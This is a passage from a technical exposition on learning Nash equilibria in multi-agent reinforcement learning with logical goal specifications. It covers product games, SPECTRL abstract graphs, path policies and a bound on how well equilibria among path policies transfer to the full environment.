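That theorem is exact, but it applies to a team whose agents all maximise the same weighted sum. The best joint policy is therefore an equilibrium when everyone shares that payoff, but it may not be one when each agent cares only about its own goal. With equal weights at the intersection, the best joint policy lets every car except the black one succeed, and the black car would deviate from it.

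The learning algorithm Almanac converges to a local optimum of the weighted sum if each agent stores only its own policy, and to a global optimum if each stores the whole joint policy, up to an error from approximating the policies. In the 2021 experiments on random games with up to five agents, its average distance from the true optimum ranged from 0.01 to 0.54.

Zhu, Si and colleagues used deterministic parity automata, which need no jumps, in *Decomposing Temporal Equilibrium Strategy for Coordinated Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The environment in their model has no randomness, and they prove that translating the goals into these automata leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged.

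### Learning an equilibrium of the product game

On the product game, Nash-Q learning stores an estimate of each agent's payoff for every product state and joint action. After each step, it moves the stored estimate towards the equilibrium payoffs of the one-round game at the next state. Adalat and colleagues prove that the exploitability of the resulting joint policy on the product game converges to zero with probability 1. The proof requires that the algorithm keeps updating every reachable state and joint action with suitably shrinking step sizes, and that small errors in the estimates cause only small changes in the payoffs of the equilibrium it selects.

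That last condition can fail when agents compete. Suppose two cars are waiting at the line, and each wants to cross first without a collision. If one goes and the other waits, the first gets a payoff of 1 and the second gets 0, so there is an equilibrium in favour of each car, with payoffs (1, 0) and (0, 1). The selection rule chooses the equilibrium with the highest total payoff and breaks ties by the highest minimum, but these two are equal on both counts. A tiny error in the estimates can therefore flip the choice and switch the payoffs passed back to earlier states between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the theorem does not cover this game.

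In 2023, Hu, Gaglione and colleagues developed a similar method for two agents in *Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines in Stochastic Games*, using reward machines, which are automata that give rewards on their transitions. Their convergence proof requires every one-round game encountered during learning to have either an outcome that is best for both agents or a saddle point, a special kind of equilibrium. The method found equilibrium policies in three small case studies after about 1,000 to 7,500 episodes.

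A product game can also make learning slow because the only reward comes at the end. To reduce this problem, Adalat and colleagues use counterfactual experience replay (CER), their name for taking a recorded stretch of play and recomputing the automaton states and final reward as if the stretch had begun in a different automaton state. They can do this because the automaton's rule is known even when the environment's probabilities are not. For example, from one stretch in which the intruder breaches without colliding, the learner can learn what happens from "open", "met" and "lost".

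### The 2026 experiments

Adalat and colleagues tested these ideas on eight game instances. Four are pursuit games on a slippery grid, with one guard and one or two intruders. In the classic version the intruders try to reach a target without colliding, and in the capture version the guard tries to catch them. In Coins, each of two players must collect a coin of its own colour before collecting one of the other player's colour. In Stag Hunt, two players must choose "stag" together twice in a row and then make matching choices for the rest of the 20 rounds. In Commons Harvest, four players each try to collect an apple without being zapped. In Territory, two players race to make the first sole claim on a resource.

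The learners were IPPO and IQL, in which each agent learns separately; PR2 variants of both, which model how opponents will respond; and Nash-Q. The researchers trained each with and without CER, using five random seeds. For each game, they selected the learner and agent with the highest average success, then re-evaluated that learner's joint policy on 1,000 new runs per seed. The selected agents succeeded more than 90% of the time in six of the eight games, 81.7% of the time in Commons Harvest, and 50.3% of the time in Coins.

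The table also includes the agents that the researchers did not select. The figure in brackets is the success probability each agent's specification requires. The last column is the approximate NashConv, the sum of the gains the researchers found by letting one agent at a time keep learning while the others' policies stayed fixed.

| Game | Selected learner | Success probability (required) | Approximate NashConv |
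|---|---|---|---|
| Classic pursuit, one intruder | PR2-IPPO | Guard 0.979 (0.1), intruder 0.020 (0.75) | 0.000 |
| Capture, one intruder | PR2-IPPO | Guard 0.000 (0.3), intruder 1.000 (0.5) | 0.000 |
| Classic pursuit, two intruders | PR2-IQL with CER | Guard 0.011 (0.5), each intruder 0.975 (0.1) | 0.008 |
| Capture, two intruders | IQL with CER | Guard 0.030 (0.05), each intruder 0.969 (0.8) | 0.002 |
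| Coins | IPPO with CER | 0.507 and 0.503 (0.4 each) | 0.044 |
| Stag Hunt | Nash-Q with CER | 1.000 each (0.9 each) | 0.000 |
| Commons Harvest | IQL with CER | 0.817 (0.8), 0.608 (0.7), 0.001 (0.3), 0.005 (0.2) | 0.206 |
| Territory | IQL | 0.923 (0.25), 0.054 (0.2) | 0.031 |

Coins and Stag Hunt were the only games in which every agent met its requirement. In most of the others, one side won nearly always. This can still be an equilibrium, since the losing agents may be unable to do better, but the high figures for the selected agents are little guide to how the rest did. Nash-Q, the only learner with a convergence proof, learned to cooperate every time on Stag Hunt, the one game it finished. It would also be an equilibrium there for both players to always choose "hare", since neither can meet the goal by changing alone, though both get 0. The exact product game preserves poor equilibria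 like this one along with the good ones.

The estimates of the success probabilities are fairly reliable. Once the joint policy is fixed, each run is an independent trial that either succeeds or fails. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, an estimate from 1,000 runs is within about 0.043 of the true probability with 95% confidence. This is enough to confirm that both players in Coins succeed with probability above 0.4. In Commons Harvest, where the first player's average of 0.817 is close to the required 0.8, the researchers could confirm the requirement for only three of the five seeds.

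### Why a failed search for a better response proves nothing

Commons Harvest was the only game in which the search for better responses gave a NashConv above the researchers' tolerance of 0.05. Its score was 0.206. NashConv sums the agents' possible gains from deviating, so a value above 0.05 does not always rule out a 0.05-equilibrium. But if 0.206 were exact, at least one of the four agents could gain 0.0515 or more, which would rule it out. The measured value is not exact, so it is evidence of instability but not proof.

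Low scores are even less informative. In the capture game with one intruder, the guard never caught the intruder under the learned joint policy, and the search found no improvement for either agent. But the guard can succeed with probability about 0.13 even against the intruder's best defence, so for any fixed intruder policy it must have a reply that succeeds at least that often. The guard could therefore gain about 0.13 by switching, so the joint policy is not a 0.05-equilibrium, despite its score of 0.000.

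One likely reason is that the search is short. In Coins, Territory and Commons Harvest, the deviating agent trains for 1,536 steps (three rounds of 512), compared with about 200,000 in the original training. A run of Commons Harvest can last 1,000 steps, so the search covers about one and a half runs. The agent also starts from its current policy and uses the same learning algorithm, so it is likely to miss the same opportunities it missed the first time.

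Measurement error is large as well. The researchers compared the old and new policies on only 32 runs in these three games. Adalat and colleagues calculate that the 95% error margin is about 0.52 with two agents and 0.56 with four, more than ten times the tolerance. By the same formula, reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 3,500 runs with two agents and 4,100 with four. The score also counts only positive differences, so noise can raise it even when no agent has improved.

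More runs would reduce the noise and could disprove the equilibrium by showing that a particular deviation is profitable, but they could not rule out every profitable deviation, because the search tries only a few of the possible policies. Ruling them all out requires calculating B_i for every agent or finding an upper bound on it. This is feasible for a game the size of the four-car intersection if the transition probabilities are known, but the learners in these experiments do not have access to them.

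## Abstract graphs and path policies

An abstract graph contains only the subgoals in an agent's goal and the orders in which the agent may reach them, so it is much smaller than the exact product game. Jothimurugan and colleagues combine the graphs of several agents and train a joint policy for each way of advancing through the combination. They then chain these policies into the candidates they test for equilibrium.

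### The SPECTRL language

The small language they use for the agents' goals is SPECTRL, which Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, designed for single robots. Its basic unit is a predicate b, a condition that holds or fails in each state. Users can define any such condition as an atomic predicate and join predicates with "and" and "or". A goal φ has one of four forms:

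φ ::= achieve b | φ₁ ensuring b | φ₁ ; φ₂ | φ₁ or φ₂

As in the intersection goals, "achieve" requires b to hold in some state, and "ensuring" requires b to hold in every state. The goal "φ₁ ; φ₂" is true if the trajectory can be split into two parts so that φ₁ is true of the first and φ₂ is true of the second. The goal "φ₁ or φ₂" is true if at least one of φ₁ and φ₂ is true.

The two parts of a sequence share no state, so "achieve b ; achieve b" requires b to hold in two different states. Brackets determine how long a constraint lasts. The constraint c must hold throughout "(achieve a ; achieve b) ensuring c", but only during the first part of "(achieve a ensuring c) ; achieve b".

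*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) describes SPECTRL as a fragment of linear temporal logic that combines reach-avoid tasks, in which an agent must reach one set of states while avoiding another. SPECTRL cannot join two goals with "and", so a robot that must visit a depot and a shop in either order needs the goal "(achieve depot ; achieve shop) or (achieve shop ; achieve depot)". It also cannot express goals that repeat forever, such as repeatedly returning to the depot.

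### From a car's goal to its graph

If a colour again means that the car of that colour has crossed, the black car's goal is

achieve (black ∧ ¬green ∧ ¬orange) ensuring (no collision).

The grammar has no "not", but a user can define "green has not crossed" as an atomic predicate.

An abstract graph is a directed acyclic graph with one initial vertex and one or more final vertices. Each vertex v has a subgoal region β(v), a set of environment states. Each edge has a set of safe trajectories that an agent may follow from the region of its start vertex to the region of its end vertex. Each final vertex also has a set of safe trajectories, which the agent may follow after it arrives.

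The black car's graph has two vertices, "start" and "crossed", and one edge between them. The region of "start" contains every state. The region of "crossed" contains the states in which black is across and green and orange are not. Each car has five possible locations, so this is 80 of the 625 states, minus any in which cars have collided. Safe trajectories have no collisions, both on the edge and after arrival. The blue car's graph has the same shape. Its "crossed" region contains the states in which blue is across and black is not, and its safe trajectories also keep blue a car length ahead of green and orange.

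Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, give a rule for each of the four forms:

- For "achieve b", draw an initial vertex, a final vertex whose region is the set of states satisfying b, and an edge between them along which every trajectory is safe.
- For "φ₁ ensuring b", take the graph of φ₁ and remove everything that violates b from its regions (except the initial one) and its safe trajectories.
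- For "φ₁ ; φ₂", drop the initial vertex of the second graph and draw edges from each final vertex of the first graph to the vertices that came directly after it. A trajectory along such an edge must first respect the constraints of φ₁ and then those of φ₂.
- For "φ₁ or φ₂", merge the two initial vertices.

In one example, a robot starts in the bottom-left room of a nine-room building. It must reach the top-left or the bottom-right room, and then the top-right room, while avoiding an obstacle. The rules give a graph with four vertices and four edges, with one path through each of the two intermediate rooms. The graph is built from the goal alone, so it includes an edge from the bottom-right room to the top-right one, even though the building has no direct route between them. The problem appears only when a policy trained for that edge keeps failing.

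A goal with |φ| operators has a graph of at most |φ| + 1 vertices, but the deterministic automaton for the same goal can have exponentially many states in |φ|. The graph is smaller because it does not specify which path a trajectory takes or when each subgoal counts as reached, while a deterministic automaton must track all the possibilities at once.

### When a trajectory satisfies the graph

A trajectory s₀, …, s_t satisfies an abstract graph if there is a path u₀ → u₁ → … → u_ℓ from the initial vertex to a final one, and steps 0 = k₀ ≤ k₁ < … < k_ℓ ≤ t, such that

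- the state at step k_z lies in the region β(u_z), for every z;
- the part of the trajectory from k_z to k_(z+1) is safe for the edge u_z → u_(z+1), for every z < ℓ;
- the part from k_ℓ to the end is safe for the final vertex u_ℓ.

The 2021 paper proves that a trajectory satisfies the graph exactly when it satisfies the goal. Its trajectories are infinite, and a goal is met once some finite prefix satisfies it, so a collision after the black car had crossed would not matter. The 2022 paper on equilibria applies the goal to the whole finite run, so the same collision would make the black car fail.

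Here is a short run of the intersection game, with each car's location at each step (1 is the intersection and 0 is across).

| Step | Blue | Black | Green | Orange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The run satisfies the black car's graph with k₁ = 3. It satisfies the blue car's graph with k₁ = 1 or k₁ = 2, since at both steps blue is across and black is not.

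### The product abstract graph

To train a joint policy for several agents, Jothimurugan and colleagues choose a set B of active agents, whose goals the policy should meet, and combine their graphs into a product abstract graph. Each vertex of this graph consists of one vertex from each active agent's graph. Each edge moves at least one active agent along an edge of its own graph and leaves the others where they are. The agents that move are the edge's progressing agents, and the other active agents are waiting. The final vertices are those at which every active agent has finished.

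For B = {black, blue}, the product has four vertices. Written with black first, they are (start, start), (crossed, start), (start, crossed) and (crossed, crossed). Five edges connect them, and they form three paths from the initial vertex to the final one:

- black crosses, then blue;
- blue crosses, then black;
- both progress along the single edge from (start, start) to (crossed, crossed).

No run can achieve the path on which black crosses first, because blue's region requires that black has not crossed yet, and cars do not reverse. The product still contains this path, for the same reason that the nine-room graph contains an edge with no direct route.

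On the single edge, each car must reach its region before the edge is complete, but the cars can cross at different steps and in either order. The run in the table therefore fits two of the three paths. It can count as blue's edge during steps 0 to 1 followed by black's during steps 1 to 3, or as the single edge during steps 0 to 3.

### What it takes to achieve an edge

A stretch of play achieves a product edge if every active agent meets its conditions. A progressing agent must enter its next region at some step of the stretch. Play must be safe for the edge it is taking up to that step, and then safe for every edge leaving its new vertex until the end of the stretch. For a waiting agent, the whole stretch must be safe for every edge leaving its current vertex. If an agent has reached a final vertex, play must be safe for that vertex instead. Agents outside B have no conditions.

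Because an agent must stay safe for every edge it might take next, the condition can be stricter than its goal. Suppose a courier has the goal "(achieve north office ensuring not in the lift) or (achieve south office ensuring not on the stairs)". This goal allows it to climb the stairs on the way to the north office. But while it waits, it must avoid both the lift and the stairs, because it could still go to either office.

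An edge that joins two parts of a sequence has two constraints, the first part's followed by the second's. An agent that is not yet progressing along such an edge must satisfy the first constraint. For example, a second courier has the goal "(achieve parcel ensuring lamp off) ; achieve roof". Its goal allows it to switch on the lamp as soon as it has the parcel, but the product condition requires it to leave the lamp off until the current edge is complete.

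The strictness lets one edge policy serve many paths. A learner trains each edge's policy without information about which edge will follow. If the courier had already used the stairs, a path continuing to the south office would have failed before its next edge began. Because the policy stays safe for every possible next edge, any outgoing edge can follow.

### Soundness, and why the converse can fail

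A trajectory achieves a path in the product graph if it splits into consecutive stretches that achieve the path's edges in order, followed by a remainder that is safe for every active agent's final vertex. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that if the path ends in a final vertex, any trajectory that achieves it satisfies the goal of every agent in B.

The proof takes one agent at a time and keeps only the edges on which it progresses. These edges form a path through the agent's abstract graph, and the agent reaches the regions in the right order. It remains to check the interval between arriving in one region and starting to progress towards the next, when the agent is either waiting or finishing the earlier edge. Either way, play is safe for every edge it might take next, including the one it takes. This interval and the progress that follows therefore form one safe trajectory for that edge.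 The whole run satisfies the agent's graph and so its goal.

The converse can fail, as a run with the two couriers shows.

| Step | Courier 1 | Courier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the stairs | Lamp off |
| 3 | On the stairs | Picks up the parcel, lamp off |
| 4 | On the stairs | Switches the lamp on |
| 6 | Reaches the north office | Lamp on |
| 8 | In the north office | Reaches the roof |

Both couriers meet their goals, since courier 1 never uses the lift and courier 2 keeps its lamp off until it has the parcel. But the run achieves no path in the product graph. Every path contains an edge on which courier 2 gets the parcel, and that edge must be complete by step 3, because courier 2 switches its lamp on at step 4. Courier 1 has not reached an office by then, so it is waiting on that edge and should not be on the stairs. A method that searches only for runs that achieve product paths would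 give no credit for this run, even though both couriers succeed.

This cannot happen with the four cars, because each car's graph has a single edge. Any run in which all the active cars succeed therefore achieves the product edge on which they all progress together.

### Training the edge policies

The number of paths can be exponential in the size of the product graph, so Jothimurugan and colleagues train one joint policy per edge and reuse it on every path that contains the edge. They treat the agents as a single cooperative learner that chooses the joint action and receives a reward of 1 if play achieves the edge. In their experiments they used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state.

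The method trains policies for edges leaving the initial vertex from the environment's initial state. For any other vertex, the starting states depend on how play got there, so the method processes vertices in topological order, training every edge into a vertex before any edge out of it. This order exists because the graph has no cycles. At each later vertex, the method runs each incoming edge policy, records the states in which successful runs complete the edge, and averages the resulting distributions to get the starting distribution for all outgoing edges. The method requires a simulator that can restart from any state it has visited.

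A path policy runs the edge policies along one path, switching to the next when play achieves the current edge. On the path where blue crosses before black, the first edge policy brings blue across, and then the second brings black across. The only memory a path policy needs is its position on the path. It is deterministic, and it keeps running the current edge policy if play never achieves that edge.

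The learner also controls the agents outside B. When only blue, green and orange are active, it can keep the black car still. This probably explains the missed equilibrium in the variant of the intersection game where blue could block the gap by stopping in the intersection. A run in which blue stops there achieves the single product edge for the three cars, but stopping earns no extra reward if black is not going to use the gap.

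### What averaging can cost

A path policy enters each region in the states its earlier edges lead to, but the average may include many other states, from paths that enter the region differently. This would do no harm if the learner had unlimited training and could choose the best action separately in every state, since the resulting policy would be best from every starting state. In practice, the number of training steps per edge is fixed, and the learner spends some of them on starting states that a given path never produces.

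The loss can be larger if the policy cannot adapt to its starting state, as with a small neural network. For example, one incoming edge might leave a robot to the left of an obstacle and another to the right, while the learner can find only policies that always pass it on the same side.

| Policy | Success from the left | Success from the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
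| Pass on the right | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.725 |

Training on the average selects the policy that passes on the right. A path that always arrives on the left then succeeds at this edge half the time, but a policy trained for that path would succeed 90% of the time. The average also gives equal weight to every incoming edge, even if one succeeds in 1% of attempts and another in 99%.

DIRL, the single-agent method from the 2021 paper, avoids this mismatch. It gives each edge a weight of −log P, where P is the success probability of the edge's policy, and uses Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the path with the lowest total weight. It trains the edges leaving a vertex only when the algorithm reaches that vertex, starting from the states produced by the best path found so far, so the starting states in training match those in the final policy. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the final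 policy succeeds with at least the product of its edges' success probabilities, which is 0.72 for two edges with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. This guarantee doesn't apply if the probabilities come from averaged starting states, so the equilibrium method has to simulate each path policy as a whole.

DIRL can do this because it needs only one good path. Shukla, Wright and colleagues (2024) go further in *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* and stop training edges that show little progress. A search for equilibria has to keep more alternatives, because some agent might deviate from the path with the highest success rate. Training each edge separately for every path that uses it would avoid the averaging but take far more training.

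### Other ways to fall short of the best policy

Even with the right starting states, each edge policy is trained only to complete its own edge. Xu and Fekri (2024), in *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning*, describe a robot that must reach a red ball and then a blue one behind a locked door. The key is in the room where the robot starts. A policy trained only to reach the red ball leaves the key behind, so the robot has to go back for it. In a game with a fixed horizon, the detour might use up the remaining time.

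An edge policy can leave the agent permanently stuck if its subgoal region contains a state from which the agent cannot continue. In an example from Ambadkar and colleagues, the region halfway to a robot's goal overlaps with a trap. The first edge policy earns its full reward by ending in the trap, and the next policy cannot reach the goal from there. Their program, AutoSpec, samples runs on edges with low success rates and repairs the graph, for example by removing the trap from the region or adding an intermediate subgoal. Any run that satisfies the repaired graph also satisfies the original goal.

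A path policy also commits to one route in advance. Subramanian, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications*, describe a robot that may pass through either of two intermediate regions on the way to its goal. The first region is better from five of the robot's ten starting areas, and the second is better from the other five. Their method learns a rule that chooses the route based on the starting area. A path policy has no such rule, so if chance determines where play enters a region, the policy follows the same path whether or not that path suits the entry point.

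### Every set of active agents, ranked by welfare

The method repeats the procedure for every non-empty set B of agents. Training policies only for the full set would restrict the search to runs in which every agent succeeds, and no such runs exist at the intersection. Smaller sets let the method propose joint policies under which some agents fail.

Of the 149 candidates for the four cars, 120 pursue a set that is hopeless because it includes black and at least one of its rivals, green and orange. These include all 75 that pursue the full set. The construction doesn't exclude these candidates, because the conflicts depend on how the cars move in the environment.

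The method therefore simulates each path policy many times to estimate each agent's probability of satisfying its goal, including agents outside B, which may succeed by chance. It then tests the policies for equilibrium in descending order of estimated social welfare and stops at the first that passes.

The ranking favours high welfare, but it does not guarantee that the result is the best equilibrium in the environment. It compares only the policies that the method trained, and a poorly trained edge policy lowers the estimated welfare of every path that uses it.

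### How many policies there are

Suppose each of n agents has a goal of L subgoals in a fixed order. In the product for m active agents, each agent either stays at one of its L + 1 vertices or advances along one of its L edges, and at least one must advance, so there are (2L + 1)^m − (L + 1)^m edges. Summing over all sets of active agents gives (2L + 2)^n − (L + 2)^n edge policies. The table compares the two counts in small cases.

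| Agents | Subgoals per agent | Edge policies | Path policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 175 | 149 |
| 4 | 2 | 1,040 | 25,635 |
| 2 | 5 | 95 | 1,685 |

With one subgoal per car, as at the intersection, there are slightly more edges than paths, so sharing edge policies saves no training. With two subgoals per car, the method can assemble 25,635 candidate path policies from 1,040 trained edge policies. This takes no further training, but the method still has to simulate each candidate to rank it.

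Let |φ| be the number of operators in the longest goal. For goals of any shape, one agent's graph has O(|φ|²) edges, so the product graph for m agents has O(|φ|^(2m)) edges. Summing over all sets of active agents among the n agents gives O((|φ|² + 1)^n) edge policies.

Jothimurugan and colleagues first count the paths on which one agent advances at a time. Such a path has at most n|φ| edges, with at most n|φ| choices at each. Every other path comes from merging neighbouring edges of one of these. The total number of path policies is 2^O(n|φ| log(n|φ|)), which grows exponentially with the number of agents and the length of their goals.

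Neither count depends on the number of states or the horizon, unlike the number of joint policies in the environment. The number of training steps per edge is also a constant, set by the user. But an edge usually needs more steps in a larger environment, since on a longer road a learner has to get more moves right before it earns its first reward. If the user does not raise the constant, the method trains the same number of policies in a larger environment, but they are likely to be worse.

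## When an equilibrium among path policies fails in the environment

Cooperative training produces the path policies, and ranking them by welfare does not show whether any agent would gain by deviating. A designer could first check whether any agent would gain by switching to another of these path policies. But agents in the environment can also act in many ways that no path policy covers, so a joint policy that passes this check may be far from an equilibrium there. The size of the gap depends on which behaviors the path policies leave out.

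### The path-choice game

Suppose we have K path policies, each a joint policy with one component per agent that gives that agent's actions. In the path-choice game, every agent picks one of these path policies before play starts and then follows its own component of it. If all agents pick the same path policy, they play it as trained. Otherwise, they play a combination that never occurred in training. Agent i's payoff is its satisfaction probability J_i in the environment, which a program can estimate by running the chosen components together many times.

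This game serves only to isolate one source of error. Jothimurugan and colleagues use a different algorithm. They add threats against deviators to each candidate, then test it against every deviation possible in an estimated copy of the environment, rather than checking whether an agent would prefer another path.

*Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey, describes learning methods that use a similar "restricted game" in other settings. Each move in this game is a whole policy, and simulation supplies the payoffs. The methods solve the game, learn a best response to the solution, add that response to the game and repeat. *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (Bowling and Veloso, 2011) defines the corresponding restricted equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by switching to another policy in its own restricted set. The paper counts subgoals among the common restrictions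 because a subgoal forces an agent to follow one partial solution throughout a region of states.

If agents can pick their path at random, the path-choice game always has an equilibrium, because each agent has finitely many choices. Without randomness it may have none, as in the matching game.

### The transfer bound

Let σ be a joint choice of paths, and let Ĵ_i be the estimate of J_i. The bound depends on three numbers:

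- η is the largest error in the estimated payoffs, so |Ĵ_i − J_i| ≤ η for every agent and every combination of paths. Sampling noise or a wrong model of the environment can cause it.
- ε is the most that any agent could gain, according to the estimates, by switching to another component on the list.
- κ is the deviation gap. For each agent, take the highest payoff that any policy in the environment achieves against σ_−i, and subtract the highest payoff that any component on the list achieves against σ_−i. The largest of these differences is κ.

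The gap is never negative, because every component is a policy in the environment. The claim is that σ is an (ε + 2η + κ)-Nash equilibrium of the environment.

To prove it, let π_i be any policy for agent i, and let b_i be the component on the list that truly does best against σ_−i. Then

J_i(π_i, σ_−i) ≤ J_i(b_i, σ_−i) + κ
≤ Ĵ_i(b_i, σ_−i) + η + κ
≤ Ĵ_i(σ) + ε + η + κ
≤ J_i(σ) + ε + 2η + κ.

The first inequality follows from the definition of κ, since no policy beats the best component by more than this gap. The second holds because the estimate for b_i is too low by at most η. The third holds because, in the equilibrium among paths, switching to b_i cannot raise agent i's estimated payoff by more than ε. The fourth holds because the estimate for σ is too high by at most η.

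The estimation error therefore counts twice, once in an agent's current payoff and once in the payoff it could get by deviating. Several papers prove this part of the bound for games in which the estimated and true versions have the same strategies. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) shows that an exact equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2η-equilibrium of the true one. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) extends this to approximate equilibria and proves a converse, that every exact equilibrium of the true game is a 2η-equilibrium of the estimated one. A search that tolerates deviation gains of up to 2η will therefore not discard a true equilibrium because of estimation error. The bound includes κ only when the environment has policies that are not on the list.

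For a given deterministic σ, the proof requires accurate payoffs only for σ and for the combinations in which one agent switches policy. With four cars and 149 path policies each, that is 1 + 4 × 148 = 593 of about 493 million combinations. Finding σ may require payoffs for many more.

A variant of rock-paper-scissors from Bowling and Veloso shows that κ can be large even when ε and η are both zero. One player must play paper exactly half the time but can divide the other half between rock and scissors. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. In the restricted equilibrium, the other player chooses paper a third of the time and scissors otherwise, and the limited player gets −1/6 on average. Without the restriction, the limited player could always choose rock against this opponent and get 1/3 on average. So κ is 1/2, a quarter of the range of payoffs.

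### Two robots and two corridors

Two robots must cross a building through corridor A or corridor B. The list has two path policies. In one, robot 1 takes A and robot 2 takes B, and in the other they swap. The table gives the probability that each robot succeeds, with robot 1's first.

| | Robot 2 takes A | Robot 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 takes A | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.8 |
| Robot 1 takes B | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.3 |

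The joint choice (A, B) is an equilibrium among paths because robot 1's payoff would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 if it switched to B, and robot 2's would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 if it switched to A.

But robot 2 can also wait until robot 1 is out of corridor A and then take A itself, which succeeds with probability 0.95. Neither path policy includes this manoeuvre, because the learner trained robot 2's component for A with robot 1 in the other corridor, so robot 2 had no reason to wait. If this is robot 2's best policy and robot 1 cannot improve on 0.9, then κ = 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15. With η = 0.02 and ε = 0, the bound is 0 + 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19.

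Robot 2's true gain is only 0.15. The 2η allows for picking the wrong path because of estimation error, and here the paths' success probabilities are too far apart for an error of 0.02 to reverse their order. The allowance matters when two paths have similar probabilities. Suppose robot 2's true success probability is 0.80 on B and 0.84 on a third corridor, but the program estimates both at 0.82. By these estimates, robot 2 gains nothing by leaving B. If its best policy in the environment succeeds with probability 0.99, κ is still 0.15, but the gain from deviating is 0.19, exactly the bound. No smaller bound based on the same three numbers could hold in general.

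### When the gap is zero

By definition, κ is zero exactly when every agent has a component on the list that is a best response, in the full environment, to the policies the others are following. The same list can therefore have no gap at one joint choice and a large gap at another.

Calculating κ exactly is no easier than checking for equilibrium directly. It requires the value of each agent's best response, and comparing those values with J_i(σ) is enough to check for equilibrium without the path-choice game. A learned best response may be worse than the true one, as in the capture game with one intruder, and so lead to an estimate of κ that is too small. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) notes that an exact search is feasible only in small discrete games. The bound is therefore most useful when one can tell from the structure of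 the game that κ is small.

The easiest case is when the agents do not affect each other. Suppose each robot works in its own room, its movements depend only on its own actions, and its goal depends only on its own position. Whatever the others do, robot i's best payoff is the highest success probability it could reach alone. Its part of the gap is zero if some component achieves that probability. The method of Jothimurugan and colleagues trains path policies for every set of active agents, including each agent by itself. If a robot has one subgoal, cannot lose its goal after meeting it, and trains without error, its solo path policy is optimal and its part of the gap is zero.

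With more than one subgoal, an equilibrium among path policies can fail in the environment even when no agent interferes with another. Suppose a robot has to pass through a hall and then reach an exit, and the subgoal region is the whole hall.

| Where the robot enters the hall | Chance of getting there | Chance of reaching the exit from there | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left side | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
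| Right side | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 |

The first edge policy maximises the chance of reaching the hall, so it heads for the left side. If no other path is available, κ is 0.855 − 0.475 = 0.38. The region is too coarse because it treats two places as equivalent when only one is a good place to continue from.

A path policy's commitment to one route can have the same effect. Suppose a robot's goal is to reach either a north or a south exit, and wind pushes it north or south with equal probability on its first step. From the north side it can reach the north exit with probability 0.9 and the south exit with probability 0.2, and from the south side these probabilities are swapped. A path policy that commits to one exit succeeds with probability 0.55, while a policy that chooses the exit on the side where the wind has pushed the robot succeeds with probability 0.9, so κ is 0.35.

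When agents do interact, a further difficulty is that a path policy moves to the next edge only after all the progressing agents have reached their subgoals. Suppose robot 2 switches to a path policy whose first edge requires robot 1 to reach the depot, while robot 1 is following a different path and going elsewhere. That edge never ends, so robot 2 finishes its own part and then keeps running the first edge policy until time runs out, even if its next subgoal is in the adjoining room. Robot 2 therefore gains nothing by switching in the path-choice game, although in the environment it could walk to that room.

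Interaction does not always lead to a gap. In the four-car game, take the plan in which every car except black succeeds, with blue, black, green and orange starting at locations 1, 2, 3 and 4. The list also contains a path policy in which only black is active. If black's component of that policy drives at full speed while the other cars carry on with their plan, black follows blue through the intersection and crosses ahead of green. This requires blue's first move and black's first two moves to succeed, which happens about 86% of the time. The path-choice game would therefore rule out this plan, because the profitable deviation is on the list. If all of black's components on the list waited for the other cars, the game would not include this deviation.

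Discounting favours fast policies, so components that wait are rarer than they should be. Jothimurugan and colleagues trained edge policies with a discount factor of 0.9 in their 2022 experiments. At that rate, a success probability of 0.95 after waiting two extra steps is worth only 0.95 × 0.9² ≈ 0.77, less than a success probability of 0.8 without the wait. The learner would discard a policy like robot 2's even if exploration had found it.

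### Equilibria that no path policy expresses

Leaving policies out of an agent's restricted set makes some joint choices look more stable than they are. It can also exclude equilibria that the environment has. Bowling and Veloso prove that a Nash equilibrium of the environment is also a restricted equilibrium if every agent's policy in it belongs to that agent's restricted set.

One such case is the variant of the intersection that Jothimurugan and colleagues label φ², in which blue can help green and orange by blocking the way. With the starting positions above, blue waits at location 1 until the other two have reached locations 2 and 3. The three cars then set off together, and green enters the intersection as blue leaves it.

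Black still has a small incentive to deviate, because it has nothing to lose. It can drive in at the moment blue leaves and hope that green's move fails. This works only if blue's move and two of black's moves succeed and green's fails, which has a probability of about 0.04. The plan is therefore an approximate equilibrium, within the tolerance of 0.06 that Jothimurugan and colleagues used in their experiments.

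Whether blue stops is a matter of chance. The learner controls black while it trains the other three cars, so it gains nothing by making blue stop. It loses nothing either, because the edge is complete only when orange, which has the farthest to go, is across.

The results fit this explanation. Over ten runs, the method's average social welfare was 0.55 on φ², with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 0.49 on the original goals, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Welfare is about 0.75 when three cars succeed, so if blue happened to stop in two or three runs, that would produce roughly the average and spread on φ². This is only a guess, because Jothimurugan and colleagues report averages and describe the outcome as one in which two cars succeed.

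No amount of checking deviations can recover a missing equilibrium, because the check applies only to candidates the method has already proposed.

### Adding and splitting subgoals

Since both losses come from a list that is too short or too coarse, one remedy is to change the subgoals. AutoSpec, the 2025 program of Ambadkar and colleagues, does this for a single agent. It tries four repairs in order on each edge that fails too often:

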